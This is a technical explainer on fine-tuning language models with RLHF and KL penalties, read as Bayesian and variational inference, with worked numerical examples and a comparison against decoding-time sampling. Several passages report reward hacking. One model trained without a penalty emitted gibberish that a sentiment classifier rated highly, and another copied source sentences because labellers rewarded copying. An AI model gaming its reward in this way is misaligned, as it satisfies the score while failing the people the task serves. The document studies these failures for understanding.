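# Fine-tuning and decoding-time control of language models: RLHF and direct preference optimisation as variational inference

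## A language model as a probability distribution, and two ways to change it

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a text, it computes how likely each possible next fragment is; the software around it picks one fragment, appends it and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, and it learns to imitate that writing, including the bad parts. They can then make its output more useful or less offensive in two ways. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model that determine its probabilities. *Decoding-time control* changes the procedure that turns probabilities into text, without changing the weights.

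The best-known kind of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer and usually adds a penalty for differing too much from the original model. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed that this penalised training is a way of updating a probability distribution on evidence. Many decoding-time methods sample from the same updated distribution, or a similar one, without any training. When both approaches target the same distribution, they can be compared by how closely they approximate it and how much computation they need.

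### From scores to text

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. At each position the network outputs one real number per token, the token's *logit*. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

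where z(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a vocabulary of three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 28.47, so the probabilities come out at 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Only the gaps between scores matter. Adding 10 to all three multiplies every exponential by the same factor, and the factor cancels.

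The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. A reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. A language model is therefore a distribution over complete texts, even though it computes probabilities one token at a time. Below, x is a complete reply to a fixed prompt, and π0(x) is its probability under the *base model*, the model before the change being discussed.

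*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares sampling a token to throwing a dart at a line of length one. The line is divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. The dart lands uniformly at random, and the piece it hits is the next token. Repeating this token by token produces each complete text with exactly the probability given by the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. This procedure involves no approximation, but sampling from a modified distribution generally does.

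In practice most systems modify the distribution a little. *Greedy decoding* always picks the likeliest token, which tends to produce flat and repetitive text. Its output is also quite unlike a typical sample. If the likeliest token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, random sampling reproduces the greedy path about once in 2,900 attempts. *Temperature* divides all logits by a number τ before the softmax. The three tokens above have probabilities 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002 at τ = 0.5, and 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122 at τ = 2. *Top-k sampling* keeps only the k likeliest tokens, and *top-p sampling* keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. Both cut off the tail of the distribution, which helps because unlikely tokens add up over a long text. If implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will contain about fifteen of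 them, and the model conditions everything it writes afterwards on each one.

### Changing the draw or changing the weights

A developer who is tired of stories that begin "Once upon a time" can suppress the last word at decoding time. In an example on an OpenAI help page, the prompt is "Once upon a" and the developer sets a bias of −100 on the two tokens that spell "time" with and without a leading space. The software adds the bias to those tokens' logits before the softmax, which multiplies their weight by e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44. The network is unchanged and computes the same logits as before, so "time" returns if the developer leaves the bias out of the next request. The bias applies only to those two tokens, and OpenAI warns that the word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens.

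To fix this by fine-tuning, the developer could continue training the model on a few thousand stories with other openings, or score the model's own stories and train it towards the high scores. Both methods change the weights, so nobody has to pass a setting at run time. The new habit may well carry over to prompts that nobody thought of, such as a request for a fairy tale in French, but it may also carry over to places where the developer doesn't want it. Fine-tuning also leaves "time" with some probability, because a softmax over finite scores never outputs zero.

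Decoding-time control requires control of the sampling software, which customers often don't have. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value.

### Four replies

Real models have far too many possible outputs to list, so a miniature is useful. One prompt has four possible replies, with these probabilities under the base model and these rewards:

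| Reply | Base probability π0(x) | Reward r(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 |
| D | 0.05 | 2 |

The *reward* r(x) is a number that measures how good a reply is. It can come from a model trained on human judgements, a classifier that detects offensive language, or a checker that runs a program and tests the result. The base model's average reward here is 0.5·0 + 0.3·1 + 0.15·2 + 0.05·2 = 0.7. A model that returns only C, only D or any mixture of the two has an average reward of 2, the maximum. The reward doesn't distinguish between these models, but we can compare them with the base model, which produces C three times as often as D.

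### Measuring how far a model has moved

The standard measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p‖q) is how much more probable p makes a text than q does, measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged over texts drawn from p. It is never negative and is zero only when p and q are equal.

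If p is a model that always returns C and q is the base model, three of the four terms vanish because p gives A, B and D no probability. The remaining term is 1 · ln(1/0.15) = 1.90. The same calculation gives ln(1/0.05) = 3.00 for a model that always returns D, and 0.69 for one that always returns A. C and D bring the same reward, but a model that always returns D is further from the base model than one that always returns C.

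KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. KL(base||always C) is infinite because the base model returns A half the time and the other model never does. If the other model instead gives C probability 0.97 and each other reply 0.01, both directions are finite: 1.72 with the new model first and 2.78 with the base model first. If each 0.01 is reduced to 0.0001, the figures become 1.89 and 6.69. As these probabilities approach zero, the first figure approaches 1.90 and the second grows without limit. This is why Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats "KL distance", a common phrase among engineers, as a colloquialism, since a true distance would be the same in both directions.

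Engineers can't sum over all texts for a real model, so they estimate the divergence from samples. They draw texts from p and average ln p(x) − ln q(x), which requires only the two models' probabilities for the sampled texts. The samples have to come from the first distribution, so to estimate KL(πθ||π0), where πθ is the model with its current weights θ, they must sample texts from the model being trained.

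The names of the two directions depend on which distribution is fixed. Under the convention explained in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026), a model is fitted to a fixed target, so *forward KL* is KL(target||model) and *reverse KL* is KL(model||target). If the model can match the target exactly, both reach zero at that match, and minimising either gives the same answer. Otherwise, they lead to different compromises. For example, suppose the target puts 0.49 on A, 0.49 on D and 0.01 on each of B and C, and only two models are available. One returns A with probability 0.97 and each other reply with probability 0.01, and the other gives every reply probability 0.25.

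| Available model | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always A | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Even spread | 1.27 | 0.60 |

Reverse KL is lower for the model that almost never produces D. It averages over the model's own replies, so the model's error on D gets little weight. Forward KL averages over the target, where D appears half the time, so it is lower for the model that spreads its probability evenly, even though that model puts half its probability on replies the target almost never contains. Textbooks call the first behaviour "mode-seeking" and the second "mode-covering".

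Ordinary training on text maximises the average log-probability that the model gives the training data. This minimises the forward KL divergence from the data to the model, which equals a constant minus that average. RLHF with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that whether RLHF narrows a model's output depends on the target distribution, which the penalty helps shape, as well as on the tendency of reverse KL to seek modes. With a weak penalty, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, the target itself can be concentrated, and then even a model that fits it perfectly produces little variety.

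Temperature sampling is a simple case of the same trade-off between score and divergence. Ji and colleagues show that the softmax at temperature τ is the distribution that maximises the expected score plus τ times the entropy, where entropy is the average of −ln q(v) and measures how spread out the distribution q is. For the three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0 at τ = 1, the softmax has an expected score of 2.64 and an entropy of 0.71, which add up to 3.35. Greedy decoding has a score of 3 and zero entropy, so its total is only 3. Rewarding entropy is equivalent to penalising the reverse KL to a uniform distribution. RLHF poses the same problem with the base model in place of the uniform distribution and whole replies in place of single tokens.

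### Bayes' rule and the normalising constant

Bayes' rule is a way to update probabilities on evidence. We start with the *prior*, the probability of each possibility before the evidence. We multiply each prior probability by the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true. We then divide each product by the sum of all the products, called the *normalising constant*, Z, so that the results add up to one. These results are the *posterior*.

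Suppose a reader approves of reply A with probability 0.2, of B with probability 0.4, and of each of C and D with probability 0.8. We draw a reply from the base model, and the reader approves of it. To find the probability that it was each of the four, we multiply each reply's prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.10, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.04, and divide by the sum, Z = 0.38. The posterior probabilities are about 0.26, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.11. A was the most likely reply under the base model, but B and C are now more likely. D's probability has roughly doubled, but D is still the least likely because its prior was so low.

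Rewards are not probabilities of anything, so they need a conversion first. Korbak and colleagues use exp(r(x)/β) in place of the likelihood, where β is a positive number and a small β makes the evidence strong. The posterior is then

π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

and Z is the sum of π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all texts.

For real texts, that sum is too large to compute. The numerator is easy to compute for any one text, by multiplying the model's probability for the text by the text's score. But Z sums over all possible texts, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different texts of only twenty tokens. Even knowing Z would not make it practical to sample directly from the posterior, because a model writes one token at a time. Drawing the first token correctly requires the total posterior weight of all the texts that begin with each candidate token, and those sums are about as hard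 to compute as Z.

### Fitting an approximation or drawing samples

Statisticians have lived with this problem for decades, and they have two main families of answers. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, describe the first. *Variational inference* picks a family of distributions that one can compute with and searches it for the member q with the smallest reverse KL to the posterior. This looks circular, since the posterior contains the unknown Z. Write w(x) for the numerator, prior times likelihood, and the divergence splits in two:

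KL(q||posterior) = (average under q of ln q(x) − ln w(x)) + ln Z.

The last term is the same for every q, so minimising the part in brackets gives the same q as minimising the whole expression, and it doesn't require knowing Z. The negative of the part in brackets is the *evidence lower bound*, so named because it never exceeds ln Z. In the approval example, if q always returns C, the bound is ln 0.12 = −2.12, while ln Z = ln 0.38 = −0.97. The gap of 1.15 is the KL divergence from q to the posterior.

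Sampling methods produce draws that follow the posterior, exactly or in the limit, without fitting anything. The simplest is rejection sampling, which draws a reply from the base model, keeps it with probability equal to its likelihood, and otherwise discards it and draws again. The kept replies follow the posterior exactly. With the reader's approval as the test, 38% of draws are kept, so each kept reply takes 2.6 draws on average. The method needs likelihoods no greater than one, or a known upper bound to divide them by, and it requires a very large number of draws when almost none are kept.

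Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead starts from one draw and repeatedly alters it at random, under a rule that makes the chain visit each possibility in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. A common form of the rule uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so Z cancels. Sequential Monte Carlo suits text well because it works on unfinished strings. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a version that keeps a population of partial texts. Each step extends every text by one token and multiplies its weight by the token's probability under the target divided by its probability under the distribution that proposed it. When a few texts hold most of the weight, the algorithm redraws the population in proportion to the weights, replacing low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. If only finished texts receive a reward, the ratio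 for each token has to be estimated before the text is complete, and the results depend heavily on how good the estimate is.

The choice between the families is mostly a trade-off between speed and exactness. Variational inference tends to be faster, but Blei and colleagues point out that it can only find a distribution close to the posterior, with no guarantee of reaching it, and that it generally underestimates the posterior's spread, as the table above would suggest for reverse KL. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo and Variational Inference* (2014) notes that MCMC samples are guaranteed to get arbitrarily close to the exact posterior given enough steps, but that in practice nobody knows how many steps are enough.

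A run-time sampler repeats its work for every output, whereas a fitted model does the work once, in training, and then produces each output in a single run of fixed length. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) describes this as amortising the run-time sampler's computation. This is a strong argument for training when a chatbot has millions of users, but a much weaker one when only a few hundred outputs are needed and they have to be right.

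Korbak and colleagues apply this division to language models. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty is variational inference, and the family is the set of distributions that the model's weights can express, which may not contain the posterior. Decoding-time methods correspond to sampling and leave the base model unchanged. The choice of target is independent of both, so a disappointing result can come from a wrong target or a poor approximation. If the reward of 2 for reply D was a mistake, even a perfect sampler will reproduce the mistake, and more computation will not help. The approximation may be at fault if the reward was right but the model still rarely returns D, and in that case a better reward function will not fix the problem.

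## Reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language model is scored on the text it produces, but no formula can distinguish a good summary from a bad one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) therefore asked people to compare texts and trained a second model to predict their choices. They used that model's output as the reward and subtracted a KL penalty. They added the penalty mostly as a precaution, but it also determines which distribution the training aims at.

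### From human choices to a reward

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. For each prompt, a labeller picked the best of four replies. The researchers asked for choices because people struggled to give consistent numerical scores.

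The *reward model* is a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs one number per reply. Training adjusts it to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula

P(labeller picks reply b) = exp(r(b)) / Σ exp(r(i)),

where the sum runs over the four replies. This is the softmax again, with rewards in place of logits. If A, B, C and D have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 2, the formula predicts that a labeller picks A 5% of the time, B 15%, and C and D 40% each.

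The last stage uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that restricts how much a single update can change the model's probabilities. The model writes a reply x, and the algorithm computes

R(x) = r(x) − β · ln(πθ(x)/π0(x)).

The second term is a deduction for replies that the model now produces more often than the base model did. PPO changes the weights so that replies with a high R become more likely, and Ziegler and colleagues ran it for two million replies. The average of that logarithm over the model's own replies is KL(πθ||π0), so the training maximises

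J(πθ) = (average of r(x) under πθ) − β · KL(πθ||π0).

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It encourages varied output, and it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. In the two style tasks it was also part of the task definition, since the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so they adjusted β during some runs to hold the divergence at a chosen value, such as 10 for the cheerful style.

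The style tasks needed very little data. After training on 5,000 human choices, the new model produced continuations that labellers preferred to the old model's in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the recipe to GPT-3 and to the requests that OpenAI's customers actually sent, which produced the InstructGPT models. The developers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on replies that labellers had written themselves. That intermediate model, and not the raw GPT-3, is the π0 in the penalty. About 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine replies per prompt, and a ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. For a pair in which the labeller preferred reply w to reply l, the training maximises

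ln σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

The difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one reply to the other. Adding a constant to every reward leaves these differences unchanged, so InstructGPT's developers chose a constant that gave the labellers' own replies an average reward of zero. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which limits how much any reward model can learn from their preferences.

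### Reward without a penalty

With β at zero, J is the average reward, which is highest only when the model gives no probability to any text with less than the top reward. If a single text has the top reward, the best model returns that text every time. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*. They list signs of it in research on translation, summarisation, dialogue, video captions and code, where models trained for reward alone became repetitive and less fluent.

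A common illustration, adapted from *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* by Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), shows samples from a model trained with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. The model ended up writing "Paris" as often as it could, although a second mention earns nothing. A model that wrote ordinary, varied sentences with one "Paris" in each would have scored just as well, but the average reward doesn't favour that model, and repetition is an easy way to reach the maximum. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.3 at every position, a text of twenty tokens has less than a one in a thousand chance of lacking the word. Korbak and colleagues write that pure reward maximisation "unavoidably" leads to collapse. This is true when a single text has the highest reward, but when many texts tie for the highest reward, the objective permits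 collapse without requiring it.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model without the penalty. The reward came from a classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, that estimated how positive a text was. Whatever the prompt, the model answered with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and the classifier rated its output 99.97% positive on average. The classifier was wrong about gibberish, which it had presumably never seen in a review, and the model returned nearly the same gibberish every time. A better classifier would fix only the first problem. Korbak and colleagues stress that, without the penalty, even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would lead the model to give only one answer.

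Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, but the model still produced gibberish, although it was more varied. An entropy bonus pulls the model towards the uniform distribution, and nearly all strings of random tokens are nonsense. The output had to stay close to a distribution that already consisted of sensible text.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

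Ziegler and colleagues stated the optimum of J without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, supplied a short proof. Write π*(x) for the posterior π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, and E for the average over texts drawn from πθ. By definition,

J(πθ) = E[r(x)] − β · E[ln πθ(x) − ln π0(x)].

Collect everything in one average and take out the factor −β:

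J(πθ) = −β · E[ln πθ(x) − ln π0(x) − r(x)/β].

Since r(x)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), the last two terms combine:

J(πθ) = −β · E[ln πθ(x) − ln(π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β))].

The product inside the second logarithm is the posterior before normalisation, which is Z·π*(x):

J(πθ) = −β · E[ln πθ(x) − ln π*(x) − ln Z].

Z is the same for every text, so it can leave the average, and what remains is a KL divergence:

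J(πθ) = β · ln Z − β · KL(πθ||π*).

The weights θ appear only in the last term, so raising J by some amount lowers the reverse KL to the posterior by that amount divided by β. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the posterior is the only optimum, where J equals β·ln Z. If no setting of the weights gives the posterior, the model with the smallest reverse KL to it has the highest J, as in variational inference.

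*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same optimum with calculus, by setting the derivative of J with respect to each text's probability to zero while requiring the probabilities to add up to one. It also states that β must be positive, the reward must have an upper bound, and the model must not produce any text that is impossible under the base model. The last condition rules out no text here, because a softmax gives every text some probability.

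For the four replies at β = 1, multiplying each base probability by exp(r) gives 0.500, 0.815, 1.108 and 0.369. These add up to Z = 2.793, and dividing by Z gives a posterior of 0.179, 0.292, 0.397 and 0.132. The identity can be checked on a few models:

| Model | Average reward | KL from base | J | KL to posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 | 0 |
| Base model | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.327 |
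| Always C | 2.000 | 1.897 | 0.103 | 0.924 |
| Always D | 2.000 | 2.996 | −0.996 | 2.023 |

In every row, J and the last column add up to ln Z = 1.027. A model that always returns C has the highest possible reward but a lower J than the base model.

The posterior changes a good deal with β:

| β | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.170 | 0.057 | 0.762 | 0.003 |
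| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.397 | 0.132 | 1.350 | 0.323 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.601 | 0.200 | 1.764 | 0.915 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 2.000 | 1.609 |

C is three times as likely as D in every row, as it was under the base model, because the two have the same reward. As β shrinks towards zero, the target approaches the base model restricted to the highest-reward replies, in their original proportions. Even an extremely weak penalty therefore fixes the ratio of C to D, but when β is exactly zero, every mixture of the two is equally good.

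Values of β used in practice look small. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts, after scaling the reward to a standard deviation of one. At β = 0.03, a summary that scores one standard deviation higher gets exp(1/0.03), or about 3 × 10^14, times the weight. The base model still matters, because the base probabilities of whole texts differ by factors of the same size. Halving the base probability of each of 48 tokens in a summary roughly cancels the advantage.

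Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little help in choosing β and leaves a known regularity unexplained. In RLHF experiments at Anthropic, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The posterior behaves this way for large β, where the gain in reward is close to √(2·V·KL) and V is the variance of the reward under the base model. In the table above, the gain divided by the square root of the KL stays between 1.02 and 1.15 from β = 10 to β = 0.1. But these values describe the ideal end points of separate runs, while the regularity describes the course of a single run, which needn't pass through those points.

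### The same objective as a lower bound

The proof above shows that J measures closeness to π*, but it takes the formula for π* as given. In an appendix, Korbak and colleagues start from Bayes' rule and arrive at J. They introduce an *optimality variable* O, which is either 0 or 1, and define

P(O = 1 | x) = exp(r(x)).

A hypothetical judge accepts a text x with probability exp(r(x)). A probability can't exceed one, so this definition requires r(x) ≤ 0. The derivation also sets β to 1.

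Neither assumption is very restrictive. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward makes them all zero or less and multiplies all the weights and Z by the same factor, so the posterior stays the same. For any other β, one can use r(x)/β as the reward. In the example, the shifted rewards are −2, −1, 0 and 0, so the judge accepts A with probability 0.135, B with probability 0.368, and C and D always.

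The probability that the judge accepts a text from the base model is

P(O = 1) = Σ π0(x) · exp(r(x)),

which comes to 0.378 here. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of accepted texts is π0(x)·exp(r(x)) divided by this sum, which is the posterior. To find an approximation to it, multiply and divide each term by πθ(x) and take logarithms:

ln P(O = 1) = ln E[π0(x) · exp(r(x)) / πθ(x)].

The average is now over texts from πθ. Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

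ln P(O = 1) ≥ E[r(x) + ln π0(x) − ln πθ(x)] = E[r(x)] − KL(πθ||π0).

The right-hand side is J with β = 1, so J is an evidence lower bound, where the evidence is that the judge accepted the text. In the example, ln P(O = 1) is −0.973. The bound equals this value for the posterior, −1.300 for the base model and −1.897 for a model that always returns C. These values fall below ln P(O = 1) by 0, 0.327 and 0.924, the same divergences as before.

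The optimality variable comes from a broader programme called *control as inference*, which Levine (2018) reviewed in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Researchers in this programme assume that an agent has behaved optimally and infer its actions, which lets them use statistical approximation methods to choose actions.

### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues call the choice of a target *modelling* and the approximation of it *inference*. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to do the modelling. If a chatbot must never curse but may otherwise talk as before, the natural target is

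π0(x) · b(x) / Z,

where b(x) is 1 if x contains no curse word and 0 if it contains one. (Korbak and colleagues print the two values the wrong way round, which would define a model that always curses. The definition in Khalifa and colleagues is correct.) If A is the only one of the four replies with a curse word, this target gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A finite reward can make A rare, but exp(r/β) is never exactly zero.

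The experiments of Ziegler and colleagues show why the split is useful, because they contain one clear failure of each kind. In the review-classifier experiment, the reward was known exactly, so the researchers could estimate the ideal posterior's score by drawing many continuations from the base model and weighting each by exp(r/β). A small version of GPT-2 trained with PPO on two million continuations scored well below that ideal at the same KL divergence, and much longer training closed most of the gap. The target was the same throughout, so the shortfall was a failure of inference, and more computation was the right remedy.

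The summaries failed in the other way. After 60,000 human labels, the model mostly copied sentences from the source. Whole copied sentences made up 71% of its output for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and the researchers suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model had learnt what the labellers rewarded, which wasn't what the researchers wanted, so a more faithful approximation to the posterior would have copied just as much.

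Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong formal framework for fine-tuning language models. They write that it leads to collapse when there is no divergence to minimise. They add that minimising a divergence works without reinforcement learning, citing Khalifa and colleagues, who got comparable results by training towards a target with the forward KL. They also object that R(x) contains πθ(x), so the "reward" for a text changes whenever the model does, whereas an ordinary reward comes from the environment and stays fixed.

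The last objection matters little in practice. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show that the dependence on θ adds a term to the gradient whose average is exactly zero. The term is proportional to E[∇ ln πθ(x)], which equals the gradient of Σ πθ(x), and that sum is always one. Standard algorithms therefore work on J without modification. Control theory had also used such penalties for over a decade before anyone applied them to GPT-2, so reinforcement learning in the broad sense already includes the objective. The argument does establish that the penalty, not the pursuit of reward, preserves fluency and variety. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) makes the related point that the form of the optimum follows from the objective and is the same for any algorithm that maximises it, including direct preference optimisation, which trains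 on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Whether a model should keep its variety

The Bayesian reading explains how the penalty prevents collapse, but some researchers doubt that collapse is always bad. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, accepts the split between modelling and inference but argues that a model with zero entropy is often desirable. In his view, the best action isn't random, so the model should produce the output that looks best given all the information it has. Someone who wants ten different ideas should make the reward depend on how much the ideas differ. He sees staying close to ordinary web text as a temporary measure that keeps the model exploring and helps the reward model stay accurate as the language model changes.

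Korbak and colleagues offer a partial answer in a footnote. Even in translation, where the user wants a single result, a full distribution is informative because it shows how uncertain the model is. The single most probable translation is also often poor, and methods that draw many samples and compare them do better. Christiano's remedy would be to reward these properties directly, which may be possible in principle but is hard to do today.

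The best choice of model depends on how far one trusts the reward. If the rewards of the four replies are exact and complete, a model that always returns C gets an average reward of 2, while the posterior gets only 1.35. If the reward model is wrong about C and its true value is −2, always returning C averages −2, the posterior averages −0.24, and the base model does best with 0.10. Keeping some variety in the replies limits the loss when the reward model is wrong, but gives up some reward when it is right.

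Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, disagrees with Christiano for roughly this reason. He expects that people will never be able to give good enough feedback on a demand like "say the truth". If so, staying close to existing data protects against a model that satisfies the feedback but misses its purpose. He also argues that if the base model is a good predictor of text, a model that equals the base model conditioned on some evidence is still a predictor, and we know what it predicts.

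The mathematics alone is not enough to support this second argument, because any distribution p over the same texts can be written as a posterior by taking β·ln(p(x)/π0(x)) as the reward. Even the model that always returns C is the base model conditioned on "the reply is C". Being a conditional of the base model is reassuring only if somebody chose and understands the condition, and if training actually reached that conditional distribution. The copied summaries show that the first requirement can fail, and the shortfall in the classifier experiment shows that the second can too.

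Jacob Hilton, who has also worked on RLHF, questions whether the exact form of the penalty matters. He expects any method that raises the reward and controls how much the model changes to work, as long as the total change is small. A well-tuned PPO can do without the penalty because its limit on each update already keeps the model from changing quickly.

The Bayesian formulas help to show when this is safe. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, studies updates whose KL penalty refers to the model that produced the latest training data instead of the original base model. One exact update of this kind multiplies each text's probability by exp(r(x)/β) and renormalises. If the result serves as the reference for the next update and the reward stays the same, then n updates lead to

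π0(x) · exp(n · r(x)/β) / Zn,

where Zn makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the original posterior with β/n in place of β. Ten such updates at β = 1 take the four replies to the row for β = 0.1. Limiting each step thus controls the speed and leaves the destination open, and the number of steps does the work that β does in J. Hilton's claim holds for a run that stops early. A run that goes on indefinitely keeps updating on the same evidence until only the top-scoring replies are left. PPO's actual updates are rougher than this, so a real run will follow the path only approximately.

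### Models that act in an environment

The discussion so far treats a reply as one finished piece of text. Christiano's position looks stronger for a model that sends queries to a search engine or talks to a person, because what happens next depends partly on something outside the model. Such a model has to make decisions, and deciding well usually means choosing the best action. Tomasz Korbak responded that one can view such a model as a separate distribution for each situation. Each distribution may then collapse onto a single best action, which is arguably what one wants from reinforcement learning. He thought the disagreement was about whether to see a language model as a decision-maker or as a model of a distribution over texts. For a system that answers questions from human knowledge, closeness to human writing could be valuable in its own right.

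Random outcomes also create a technical difficulty. Levine shows that control as inference is exact when actions have deterministic outcomes and becomes variational when outcomes are random. Appending a given token to a text is deterministic, since it always produces the same longer text, but the outcome of a tool call may be random.

Suppose a model chooses with equal base probability between a safe action with reward 1 and a query that returns reward 2 or reward 0, each half the time. Both have an average reward of 1, so there is no reason to favour either. But if we condition both the action and its outcome on optimality at β = 1, the query gets a weight of 0.5 · (0.5·e² + 0.5) = 2.10 and the safe action gets 0.5·e = 1.36, so the posterior probability of the query is 61%. Conditioning has also made the reward of 2 more likely, although the model can't control what the query returns. Variational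 inference fixes this by holding the environment's probabilities constant and fitting only the model's own choices, which leaves both actions at 50%. So for agents one should approximate the posterior under that restriction rather than try to reproduce it exactly.

Training runs for agents involve long episodes with tool calls, and the copies of the model that generate the data are often several updates behind the copy being trained. Zhang uses the outdated copy as the reference in the penalty and proves that the resulting gradients remain correct when tools return random results. The identity between J and a reverse KL still applies to each improvement step, but the prior is now whichever version of the model collected the data, and it changes as training goes on. This makes it harder to describe the final agent as a conditional of the original base model.

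### In what sense a reward is evidence

Bayes' rule normally updates a belief about something unknown. In RLHF, π0(x) is how often a model writes x, and there is no unknown "true" text to hold beliefs about. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object to the vocabulary of control as inference on similar grounds. They argue that its "posterior" generally bears no close relation to the probability that an action is the best one.

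The main example is a repeated choice among several actions. With ten actions, one is known to give a reward of 1, eight give slightly less than 1, and the tenth gives either always 2 or always −2, with equal odds. An agent with many rounds ahead should try the tenth action once, because it has a 50% chance of being the best. But that action's expected reward is zero, so exponentiating expected rewards (at a temperature of 1) gives it a probability of only about 4%. The resulting loss grows in proportion to the number of actions, even at the method's best setting. The ideal strategy loses a total of 1.5 on average compared with an agent that already knew the tenth action's reward. Thompson sampling, which draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true, loses 2.

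Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, call the exponentiated reward a "peculiar and arbitrary choice" for a probability of optimality. They describe a chain of states with an uncertain reward at the far end. An agent that uses exponentiated rewards quits with probability one half at every step, so the average number of attempts it needs to reach the end doubles with each state added. An agent that samples from the true posterior needs two attempts on average, however long the chain is.

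This version of the problem mostly doesn't arise in RLHF. A trained reward model can score any text, so there are no unknown payoffs of this kind to discover, and O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that control as inference performs very well where exploration isn't the bottleneck. The uncertainty that matters in RLHF is whether the reward model correctly predicts people's preferences, and exp(r(x)/β) doesn't account for it. A reward of 2 based on a thousand similar comparisons has the same effect as a reward of 2 for a kind of text that no labeller ever saw.

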